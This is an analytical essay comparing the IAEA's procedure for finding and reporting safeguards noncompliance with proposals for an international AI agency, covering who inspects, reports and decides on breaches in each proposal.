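# Deciding that an AI agreement has been broken: the IAEA's reporting and finding procedure as a model for an international AI agency

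## How an inspectorate and a governing board share the work

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence would need a way to decide whether a state had broken it. No organisation has that job today. Many proposals for such an organisation, called an "AI agency" here, are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. IAEA staff report what they find, and a board of governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. If the board decides that it has, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

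The obligations an AI agreement would place on states are still undecided. States might have to declare the large data centres where developers build and run the most capable models. The agreement might limit the computing power used in a single training run (the long computation that produces a model), or it might only require states to report every run above a certain size. It might also require prompt notice of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or an AI system attacking computers outside its test environment.

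Suppose inspectors find a large data centre that a state left off its declaration. The agency must establish what the building holds, who runs it and what its machines have been computing. It must then decide whether the omission violated the agreement or was only a clerical mistake, and whether to report a breach to other bodies, above all the Security Council. At the IAEA, the Secretariat (the permanent staff) establishes the facts, and the Board of Governors makes the finding of a breach and decides whether to report it.

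The Board can find a state in noncompliance long before reporting it to the Security Council. It found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. It passed the resolution to report Iran to the Security Council nearly fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

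### What the Statute requires

The procedure comes from part of Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty. Inspectors determine whether a state is keeping to its agreement and "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who heads the Secretariat. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors". The Board, made up of 35 governments, calls on the state "to remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred". It also "shall report the non-compliance" to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

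Everything else in the procedure depends on the finding of noncompliance, but the article mentions it only within the clause "which it finds to have occurred" and sets no deadline or standard of proof for it. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, treats the finding as a separate step. He reads the article as allowing the Board to take the last three steps of the process one after another or all at once.

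If the state does not correct the breach "within a reasonable time", the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's privileges as a member. These penalties are mild. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) explains that the drafters wrote the article for projects in which the agency helped a "recipient State", which they expected to be most of its work. Governments only later came to read it as covering every safeguards agreement. Cutting off help means little to a state that receives none, so serious pressure has to come from the Security Council, which can order sanctions, authorise force or ignore the report.

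Journalists and diplomats usually call this last step "referral". Findlay objects to the word because it suggests that the Board hands the case over and is no longer responsible for it. The Statute uses the verb "report", and the IAEA remains responsible for the case afterwards, continuing to inspect where it can and to write reports. The Director General also prepares the document sent to the UN in New York. In the September 2026 resolution, for instance, the Board "requests" him to report Iran, as quoted by Xinhua.

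Besides Article XII.C, the agency can bring a matter to the Security Council under Article III.B.4. That article requires it to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", with or without a finding of noncompliance. Findlay thinks the agency could use it when suspicion is strong but the evidence is incomplete. He also mentions the case of a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty while working toward a bomb.

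The Statute only partly separates the agency's staff from its member governments. Article VII bars the Director General and the staff from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. But the Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the full membership, and the same article places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The person who signs the factual report therefore works for the governments that will judge it. Some of those governments are on the Board because they have, or could have, the kind of nuclear programs the agency inspects. The outgoing Board gives a block of seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the rest.

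### What the safeguards agreement adds

The Statute gives the agency general powers. Each state's safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA, determines what inspectors may see in that country and what the state must declare. (The IAEA glossary defines "safeguards" as the technical means by which the agency verifies states' undertakings.) The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It does not use the word "non-compliance", but two of its paragraphs deal with the subject.

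Paragraph 18 gives the Board a power it can use before it has made a finding. If the Director General reports a problem, and the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act "without delay", even if a dispute over the agreement is pending. A council with the same power over an AI agreement could tell a state to hand over the records of a training run before the operator deleted them, and decide later whether the state had broken the agreement.

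Paragraph 19 lets the Board act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board need only conclude that the agency cannot "verify that there has been no diversion." It then "may make the reports provided for" in Article XII.C, after weighing how much assurance the inspections have given and allowing the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

John Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors are unlikely ever to find an actual weapon, so requiring irrefutable proof would make the system useless. He does not think ignorance alone is enough to find a breach either. If a state cooperates but a gap in the evidence remains, he would have the Board ask whether diversion is more likely than not, the usual standard in international fact-finding. If a state blocks the inspectors, he considers the obstruction itself a serious enough breach,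 and the Board does not have to decide what the state was hiding.

A state can ask the Board to consider any question about the meaning or application of its agreement, and the Board must invite the state to join the discussion. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, either side can usually demand a three-member arbitral tribunal, whose decisions bind both. But paragraph 22 of the IAEA template excludes findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes as a result, so a state can object to these but cannot take them to arbitration.

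Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report noncompliance, but paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement says only that it "may". Lawyers have argued for years over whether the Board must report a breach once it has found one.

In November 2003 the IAEA's legal counsel concluded that the Board may choose whether to report a case onward. According to Findlay, the Secretariat did not share the counsel's note with the Board. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the agency, also defends the counsel's position. She argues that the Statute is not self-executing, since a state's duties to the agency come from its safeguards agreement, and some states have such agreements without being IAEA members. The counterargument is that the Statute binds the Board and the Secretariat whatever a particular agreement contains, and that paragraph 19 refers back to Article XII.C.

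Carlson takes the second side, arguing from the negotiating history. He writes that the negotiators feared the agency would never be able to prove diversion, and added paragraph 19 so that the Board could act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". On this reading, "may" gives the Board an extra power in doubtful cases without changing its duty in clear ones. This is a persuasive account of why the paragraph exists, but the evidence is rather thin, because the official records are unavailable and Carlson relies on a 1984 review by American participants. The Secretariat cites the same negotiations to support the opposite conclusion.

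Practice has followed the counsel's reading. The Board has more than once found a breach and held back the report, and the fifteen-month delay in the recent Iranian case would be hard to reconcile with a strict "shall". The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by using the same verb in both documents, though choosing the verb would be difficult.

### From the inspector to the Board

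Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who interviewed current and former IAEA staff for his study, says a suspected violation passes through more steps than the formal route from inspector to Director General to Board. At nearly every step, someone can settle the matter or let it rest. He calls it naive to think that reports move up the formal route without anyone exercising much judgement.

A case usually starts when an operator's records do not match the state's reports, or when neither matches what the inspector sees in the building. The Secretariat calls this a discrepancy. If it involves more than a threshold amount of nuclear material, it becomes an anomaly. Events such as a refusal of access or signs of tampering on a seal also count as anomalies. The inspector first tries to resolve the matter on site with the operator or a local official. If that fails, the inspector briefs a section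 head in Vienna, who files a report with the division director and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards.

The IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards heads the safeguards department and in practice decides whether a case is credible enough to go to the Director General, although the Statute does not mention the post. The inspector's own evidence is now only part of the basis for a finding. A team for each country compares the inspection results with satellite images, open sources and intelligence from member states, and a second team has sometimes looked for flaws in the conclusion.

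The state normally knows early that something is wrong, because the department generally sends it a statement of results after an inspection, including any unresolved discrepancy. The department can then ask questions or request further access, and it sometimes calls the resulting trip a "visit" to make it easier for the government to accept.

Every month the Director General receives a running list of discrepancies and anomalies. Most are trivial, such as a broken camera or an inspection cancelled for logistical reasons. Staff have to judge which one matters, and thresholds help only so far. In the North Korean case, the first gap inspectors found was 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that counted as a discrepancy. The inspector Olli Heinonen wanted to report it to the Director General anyway, because he suspected there was more and the North Koreans had been evasive. The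 staff reported it after much argument, and the gap turned out to be an early sign of a weapons programme.

The Director General then decides whether to keep the case inside the Secretariat or take it to the Board. Often the Director General first raises the matter privately, by calling in the state's ambassador, writing to a minister or flying to the capital. A government that made an honest mistake can then correct it without a public record, and the agency avoids embarrassment if the mistake was its own.

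The same discretion can help a state that is cheating. Heinonen told Findlay that when one Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, delayed taking matters to the Board, the guilty party gained time to fix the problem before the next inspection. The Board's rules of procedure, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011), require the Director General to report to the Board "as a matter of urgency any fact which may require its intervention". But the Director General judges which facts those are, and the commentary concluded that the decision to report is largely at his discretion.

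Before the Board takes up a case, safeguards experts usually hold a technical briefing and take questions from the governors. The briefing can matter more than the formal session, because staff can share assessments there that they would hesitate to put in writing. It also lets the Secretariat learn how far the governments are willing to go. The Director General then presents a report, usually a carefully worded written one but sometimes only an oral one. The accused state may be in the room, and may even hold a seat on the Board.

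The Board's first response is almost always to ask for more information. It holds regular meetings only four times a year, in March, June, September and December, though it can call extra ones, and it prefers consensus to a vote. From the cases up to 2015 Findlay distils four courses open to it:

- It can decline to find noncompliance, usually while demanding that the state clear things up.
- It can find noncompliance and delay the onward report, to leave room for diplomacy.
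- It can find noncompliance and report it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", a category that the Board invented and that no legal document contains.
- It can find noncompliance and report it at once, expecting the Council to act.

Only the last of these resembles the sequence in Article XII.C.

### Why noncompliance has no agreed definition

The Board chooses among these courses without an agreed definition of non-compliance. When Findlay wrote, neither the Board nor the General Conference had tried to agree on one. The Secretariat's 2001 glossary, which has no legal force, defined it as "violation by a State of a safeguards agreement with the IAEA", and Findlay rightly calls this circular. Seven years later, Carlson still found no accepted definition, and thought this surprising given the possible consequences of a non-compliance finding.

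Governments have reasons to prefer a vague standard. A state that helps write a precise rule has to expect that others will one day apply the rule to it. Governments worry about frivolous or malicious accusations, and they dislike submitting to outside judgement on matters of national security. Those with seats on the Board have a further reason, because a vague standard leaves them free to consider whether the accused is an ally, or whether the Security Council would act if they reported the case. Findlay sees the same pattern across arms control, where treaties cover inspection in great detail but barely address what happens when an inspector finds something.

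As a result, similar violations can lead to different outcomes. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board found six of them in noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in noncompliance, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board considered the breaches very serious.

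In November 2004, after the South Korean case, Australia argued that only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security should count as noncompliance. That would explain why noncompliance cases belong before the Security Council. Findlay answers that the Council has no agreed test for such a threat, and that small quantities of nuclear material can make a threat look smaller or larger than it is, as North Korea and South Korea showed.

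Carlson prefers the treaty-law concept of material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. A refusal to cooperate would qualify. So would an undeclared enrichment plant, because diversion would be its most likely explanation. For lesser failures to declare, he would presume the worst until the state showed otherwise. The Board would then consider the kind and quantity of material and whether the activity fitted a plausible route to a weapon. The failure might turn out to be the result of an untrained or badly supervised national regulator.

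Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, warns that a majority could use any fixed wording to avoid reporting a threatening case that fell outside it. He would rather let precedents accumulate, as judges do with case law. Goldschmidt, by contrast, has proposed that every Secretariat report about a particular state should count as a finding of noncompliance unless it explicitly states otherwise, and that the Board should automatically pass all such cases to the Security Council. The Secretariat would then come close to establishing the facts, making the finding and reporting it onward in a single act. Findlay objects that this would give up flexibility that has served the agency well, and that a Director General who wanted to avoid the consequence could simply state otherwise in the report.

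The objection is strong. If a factual report automatically triggers a political consequence, its writers come under pressure over every line and may well write less. Still, Findlay's defence of flexibility assumes that governments have time to use it, and that they use it more to judge the evidence than to protect their friends.

An AI agreement would face this problem with some breaches more than others. A training run above a numerical limit would clearly be a breach, provided that inspectors could measure it. But if a state declared a data centre four months late, or a company didn't report an incident because it thought it too small, an AI agency's council would be in the same position as the IAEA's Board in the South Korean case. It would know that the rules had been broken but have no agreed way to decide whether the breach amounted to noncompliance.

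## What the AI agency proposals say about reporting and deciding

The IAEA Statute has gaps, but it assigns each step of a case to somebody, which most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" do not do. They describe what the agency would inspect, and sometimes what would happen to a country that broke the rules, but they seldom describe the step in between, where somebody has to decide that the country broke them. The gaps are easy to see if one asks of every proposal who inspects, who writes the report, who finds a breach, by what vote, and where the case goes next.

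### Calls for an agency, 2023 to 2026

The idea became widely known on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's leaders. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI systems far more capable than human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any development effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed its system. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then implement it.

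The authority in this plan deals with "efforts", which today mostly means companies. The IAEA makes its findings about states, because states sign the safeguards agreements. If a company fails an international safety test, somebody has to decide whether the company broke a rule or its government failed to enforce one. The post does not mention a report, a deciding body or a vote. Somebody inside the authority would have to decide when to restrict a deployment, but the post does not specify who.

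UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later, at a press conference on 12 June. He said he would be "favorable to the idea that we could have an artificial intelligence agency", one "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". The remark was not part of his opening statement, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), which was mostly about hatred and lies online and did not mention an agency. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) quotes the remark and his caveat that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He also planned an advisory body to prepare possible initiatives, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023).

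Guterres was slightly more specific on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity to "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. These three do very different things. The climate panel assesses research and has no inspectors, so an entity modelled on it would never have to decide whether an agreement had been broken. Guterres endorsed creating an entity but left its powers to governments, as his caveat required.

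The United Nations advisory body concluded in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency that could monitor states, verify their reports and enforce rules against them. It also found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

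They accepted that governments might need an agency with exactly those powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They listed possible triggers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of emerging superintelligence. They also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. These positions are hard to reconcile, because governments that wait for signs of superintelligence before they start negotiating have already waited for the threat to emerge, and they would still have to write the treaty.

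Altman returned to the subject in February 2026, and on 2 July he called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" for advanced AI. According to *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), he proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others, and did not mention the UN. A forum can coordinate policy, but it would need a treaty and a staff before it could inspect anybody.

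Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both worked on the UN advisory body. Their reply, published four days after Altman's article, calls for the agency that the body had declined to recommend, and names it the International Artificial Intelligence Agency, echoing the IAEA. The agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety testing, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about the most advanced systems. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states would start it without waiting for the United States or China. Chesterman and Hall do not mention inspections, findings or sanctions, so their agency would do almost none of the IAEA's compliance work.

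Two UN bodies on AI now exist. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened its first session in Geneva that same week, and the International Scientific Panel on AI was to present its preliminary report there. In Chesterman and Hall's account, the panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue includes every country in the discussion. On that description, neither body has the job of inspecting states or ruling on breaches. The 2024 advisory body had suggested that governments might use a policy dialogue to share information about AI incidents, as they do at the IAEA for nuclear safety, but volunteering information about an incident does not subject a government to a judgement on it.

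### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities list eight things that an international body might do about AI and group them into four model institutions. One of these, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help countries put them into practice and perhaps monitor whether those countries comply.

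Ho and colleagues give this organisation two objectives. It would harmonise regulation, so that national regulators don't each have to work out the right safety rules and companies don't face different rules in every country. It might also monitor compliance where states have reasons to undercut one another's commitments. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could check whether countries have adopted the right regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them, as ICAO does in aviation and the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Or it could detect and inspect large data centres, which they call "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They add that governments may be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

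Ho and colleagues take the IAEA analogy only as far as inspection, and set out no procedure for deciding that an agreement has been broken. At its most intrusive, the organisation could discover the undeclared data centre and send inspectors in, but a treaty's drafters would have to add all the rules for what happens next.

The drafters would first have to specify what states are obliged to do. An organisation that sets standards can tell a country that it has fallen short of one, but the country has broken an agreement only if it promised to meet that standard. A data centre is "undeclared" only if states have agreed to declare data centres above a certain size, in a document equivalent to the IAEA's safeguards agreements. That document must also give inspectors a right of entry. Because companies own many of these buildings, the government would have to guarantee access to property it does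 not run and take responsibility if an operator refuses entry.

Ho and colleagues would let the organisation monitor compliance either by itself or with industry groups. If industry groups take part, a competitor of the inspected company might help write the report on what the inspectors saw. The treaty should therefore reserve the report for staff who take no instructions from outside the organisation, as the IAEA Statute does, and give the accused state a chance to reply before the report goes any further.

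The report also needs to go to a body with the power to decide whether the agreement has been broken. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the organisation would be "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder". In a multi-stakeholder body, companies and civil society groups could sit beside governments. That may be sensible for writing standards, but it is much harder to defend for findings, because a developer could vote on whether its own government had supervised it properly. Ho and colleagues also suggest that a small group of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first. A council drawn from that group would consist largely of the states with the most to inspect. The IAEA's Board has the same weakness, but it also has many members with little or nothing to hide. The drafters would also need to choose a voting majority, a standard of proof and a deadline, and decide whether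 the accused state may vote.

Ho and colleagues discuss ways to make membership attractive, such as giving only participants access to AI technology or computing power. States might also restrict AI imports from countries that the organisation has not certified, much as they keep out flights from countries without ICAO certification. A treaty could turn these incentives into penalties for breaking the agreement. Each importing state would presumably apply them on its own authority, however, so the treaty would have to specify whether a finding obliges other states to act or only allows them to, to avoid repeating the IAEA's dispute over "shall" and "may".

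How much of the IAEA's reporting and finding procedure an agency needs depends on its founders' main objective. An agency meant to harmonise regulation can review national rules, publish their shortcomings and offer help without finding any state in breach. Some designs also certify whole countries. The full procedure becomes necessary when states suspect each other of cheating, and Ho and colleagues expect states to be most reluctant to join in that case. Governments would fear that others would secretly violate the agreement and that inspectors would pass their secrets to an adversary. Automated monitoring of large training runs might ease the worry about secrets, but it would not settle who judges the results.

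Ho and colleagues acknowledge this gap, calling it "unclear what institutional processes would satisfy the demands of legitimacy and effectiveness". Their paper surveys the options, so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a treaty. But they do not present the Advanced AI Governance Organization as a ready-made compliance body, and citing it as one overstates their proposal.

### Three blueprints with more detail

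*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), published five years before the article with Hall, sketched a considerably tougher agency. It would borrow from the IAEA a bargain that gives states a reason to join, a limited scope of authority, and lessons about structure. Its authority would rest on a few "red lines" and "a graduated approach to enforcement". The main red line would prohibit the weaponisation of AI, which in the narrow sense covers lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" and in the broad sense covers any system that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. States would also have to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to a legal owner, operator or manufacturer.

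A council could apply the traceability rule fairly easily, since it depends on whether investigators can find an owner. The test of "a real risk of being uncontrollable" would be harder to apply, because the council would have to forecast a system's behaviour, probably before any harm had occurred, and the accused state's experts would offer a different forecast. This seems much more difficult than the IAEA Board's task of deciding how serious a few grams of undeclared material are.

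Chesterman doubts that a government would raise the alarm about an AI system it had lost control of, particularly if it thought nobody would trace the system back to it. He compares this with Moscow's initial response to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, after which states adopted a treaty requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents. The agency he proposes would be a clearing house for information on "rogue" systems. Investigators would need forensic skills to identify who was responsible, a task he calls "challenging — perhaps impossible". He also sees a limit to how strong any such design can be, because fewer states would accept stricter laws or join more robust institutions.

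*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most developed account of the inspections. Its International AI Agency would grow in stages out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The agency would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised to. It could then monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic techniques that do not reveal what a data centre is computing. In one such technique, which Belfield describes for national auditors, the auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. On-site inspections would come last and stay narrow. Inspectors might examine a random sample of chips and racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

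Belfield also proposes a penalty. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state "not determined to be compliant" with the agency's safeguards. If the state came back into compliance, the members could reassess. The penalty would have real force because a few allied countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) dominate the supply chain, and chips go out of date quickly, so a state could not rely for long on the chips it already had. The plan does not depend on the Security Council, where a single permanent member can block sanctions.

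The weak point is that Belfield writes "determined to be compliant" without making clear who determines it. His abstract refers to regulatory regimes "certified" by the agency, so the agency seems to decide, but he does not name the organ within it that would do so. When he explains how a state regains access, he says "the participating states" would reassess. If the exporters decide, a handful of governments would judge their own customers and competitors. Belfield compares his scheme to Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that article requires exporters to make sure that the material will be under safeguards, which they can do without anyone judging the buyer's general record.

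Losing access to chips would also hurt some states more than others. The penalty would hurt an importer such as the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield mentions, but could hardly affect the United States, which hosts much of the industry and helps decide who gets the chips. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, so the threat would mean little to China either. Governments may also bargain the penalty away. Belfield expected the export controls to last because both American parties supported them, but in August 2025 the US government let the chip companies Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

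Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, comes closest to proposing a sequence of steps to follow after a violation. His paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He argues that governments cannot contain such models by restricting their distribution, and should build safeguards into the chips that run them. The chips would produce signed records of how much computing a training run used. A multilateral body would check these records and other declared facts, including whether the developer had completed its safety evaluations. It would look more closely if the pattern of computing did not match the declared work, if a credible third party reported a violation, if a scheduled record failed to arrive, or if a run exceeded an agreed threshold.

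His response to noncompliance has three levels:

- After initial noncompliance, the offender must correct the problem and accept closer monitoring.
- After sustained noncompliance, it loses its certification, which restricts its use of other computing infrastructure under the scheme.
- After serious or repeated violations, the case goes to "a multilateral enforcement body", and participating states may respond with export controls or cut off access to shared computing power.

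Gomes presents the last step as the counterpart of the IAEA Board's power to report a state to the Security Council. But he does not identify the enforcement body or explain who decides whether noncompliance is "sustained" or a violation is "serious". The whole scheme depends on these terms, and an accused state would dispute both. It is also unclear who the offender is, since a chip's owner, a developer and a government could each be at fault.

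Gomes would require a quorum to agree before anyone could remotely slow down chips or revoke a licence, so no single government, vendor or regulator could do either alone. An independent body could review the decision. But he also wants chips that miss a scheduled check-in to lose some capability automatically. These provisions are compatible only if the quorum approves the automatic rule in advance and does not vote on each case. This is probably right for missed check-ins, because they are simple to establish and the restriction is easy to lift. It would be a poor way to decide whether a government had deliberately hidden a data centre. Older chips, which might run for years without any such mechanism, would produce no missed check-ins, so someone would still have to inspect in person.

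### The answers side by side

In the table, "silent" means that the text does not address the question.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who writes the report | Who finds a breach | By what vote | Where the case goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An international authority | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on referral; the authority itself can restrict deployment |
| Guterres, 2023 | Silent; mentions only "mechanisms of monitoring" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
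| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly the organisation, alone or with industry groups | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on referral; states might restrict imports or access to computing power |
| United Nations advisory body, 2024 | No agency recommended for now | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Chesterman, 2021 | An agency modelled on the IAEA | IAEA as model | IAEA as model | IAEA as model | Graduated enforcement |
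| Belfield, 2024 | The agency, at first remotely and later on site | Silent | The agency or the participating states; no organ named | Silent | Chip-exporting states withhold advanced chips |
| Gomes, 2026 | A multilateral body, using records from the chips | Silent, apart from the chips' automatic records | Silent | Silent on findings; a quorum of unstated size for remote enforcement | An unnamed "multilateral enforcement body" |
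| Chesterman and Hall, 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The first and last columns are the fullest, because the proposals discuss how to detect a violation and some discuss how to punish one. The columns for the report, the finding and the vote are nearly empty. Some texts are more detailed. For example, one draft treaty that would halt the training of the most advanced models devotes its Article III to the agency, and its notes compare the agency with the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate.

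A negotiator who reads "an agency like the IAEA" in a proposal and finds no voting rule will probably assume the IAEA's practice of preferring consensus and setting no deadline for a finding. Some of these authors may want that, but few have argued for it.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics think designers should not start from the IAEA at all. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that AI is unsuited to inspection, although they call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. The London institute Chatham House published the piece two weeks after Guterres's press conference.

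Afina and Lewis conclude that verification modelled on the IAEA's would not work for AI. A nuclear weapon requires special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so it can be controlled by controlling those materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is "essentially software-based and general-purpose". Training a model may take a supercomputer, but afterwards people can copy it and use it anywhere, especially if the developer has released it openly. Afina and Lewis also argue that governments founded the nuclear regime out of fear of a known and measurable danger, while in 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. They would prefer to approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and to limit any international agency to assessing evidence and supporting negotiations.

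Belfield accepts this about the finished model but not about the process that produces it, because training at the frontier needs enormous and expensive equipment. He cites a projection that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people. The suppliers are also easier to watch than those of the nuclear industry. Each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. On the lack of agreement about the danger, he answers that leading governments already treat the most advanced AI as a security matter, and that testing will supply the missing evidence.

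That part of the objection is weaker now. In 2026 Chesterman and Hall wrote that the risks "are no longer speculative", pointing to AI agents, new cyber capabilities and the security holes recently revealed in systems around the world. The point about software remains stronger. Guterres made it himself in July 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace". Gomes reports experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspectors of large data centres would not notice that. Belfield concedes that his own scheme would be much less appealing if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power, or to spread the work over many sites.

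Each side is right about a different kind of obligation. The nuclear comparison holds reasonably well for promises to declare large data centres or to stay below a limit on computing power per training run, because inspectors can examine buildings, chips and electricity bills. It fails for promises to keep dangerous models from spreading, because a stolen copy fits on a few drives and leaves no residue for a laboratory to test. An agency could still investigate the theft, but it would depend on logs and testimony from the company that lost the model, and evidence of that kind is easy to alter.

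However, the dispute is almost entirely about detection. Even if Belfield is right, that shows only that inspectors could gather enough facts for a report. An article in Lawfare argues that anyone proposing an IAEA for AI must account for the difficulties that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate had over Iran, Syria and Russia. Nuclear inspectors had decades of practice in measuring uranium, and governments still disagreed about what the measurements obliged them to do.

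## Writing the technical report

Part of that disagreement was about wording. Some delegations on the IAEA's Board have no technical experts of their own, so they depend on the Director General's account of the evidence, and the Board has often copied his phrases into its resolutions. A Director General who writes "breach" instead of "failure to report" can largely settle a case before the Board votes, although the Statute leaves the finding to the Board.

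### The word the Secretariat stopped using

Before 2003 the term "non-compliance" caused little trouble. Hans Blix, then Director General, used it in his 1993 report on North Korea and, by some accounts, in an oral report on Romania in 1992. Laura Rockwood told Findlay that in the first three cases (Iraq, Romania and North Korea) the Board generally accepted that the state had broken its agreement and that the Security Council should be told.

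The Iran case divided the Board. The United States wanted a quick report to the Security Council and pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, to use the term "non-compliance" in his first written report, in June 2003. Other governments pressed the Secretariat to leave it out, according to Olli Heinonen. ElBaradei called the investigation "work in progress" and wrote of "failures" to report material, facilities and activities. He asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to make an explicit finding of noncompliance. They concluded that he could decide whether and when to report noncompliance and what to call it, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same thing.

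ElBaradei later wrote that he chose synonyms for "non-compliance" "so as not to prejudice the Board". If he had used the word, the Board would have come under pressure to agree with him, and under one reading of the Statute it would then have had to report Iran to the Security Council. Findlay adds practical reasons for a Director General to avoid the word. The evidence may be good enough to report but too thin for an outright accusation, and the agency would look foolish if the Board refused to back one. A state may also cooperate sooner if nobody has yet declared it guilty. Finally, the Secretariat has an interest, unrelated to the evidence, in keeping the case in Vienna, because it usually gets more work once a case reaches the Security Council, often without more money.

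ElBaradei had political reasons too. The United States had just invaded Iraq, and he feared that Iran, if pushed too hard, would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as North Korea had. Australia's delegation, and later an international commission on non-proliferation, complained that the Secretariat had let politics influence what should have been a technical recommendation. Findlay defends the decision because it makes the Board take responsibility for the finding. He is right that the Board should make the finding, but the Director General still had to exercise judgement in choosing which other word to use. Governments did not treat the alternatives as synonyms, even if the lawyers did. The table is based on Findlay's comparison of the cases up to 2015.

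| Case | Director General's words | Board's words |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Romania | Non-compliance (reportedly, in an oral report) | Non-compliance |
| North Korea | Non-compliance | Non-compliance |
| Iran | Failures, then breaches | The same words at first, non-compliance later |
| Libya | Breach | Non-compliance |
| South Korea | Failures to report; serious concern | The same words |
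| Egypt | Repeated failures; matter of concern | The same words |
| Syria | None of these terms | Non-compliance |

The Board eventually found noncompliance in the cases where the Director General wrote "breach", but not in those where he wrote only of "failures" and "concern". But Findlay calls the South Korean and Egyptian cases "relatively minor", so the Director General may have chosen milder words because the cases were less serious, and the table cannot prove that his wording affected the Board's findings.

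### Iran, November 2003: "no evidence"

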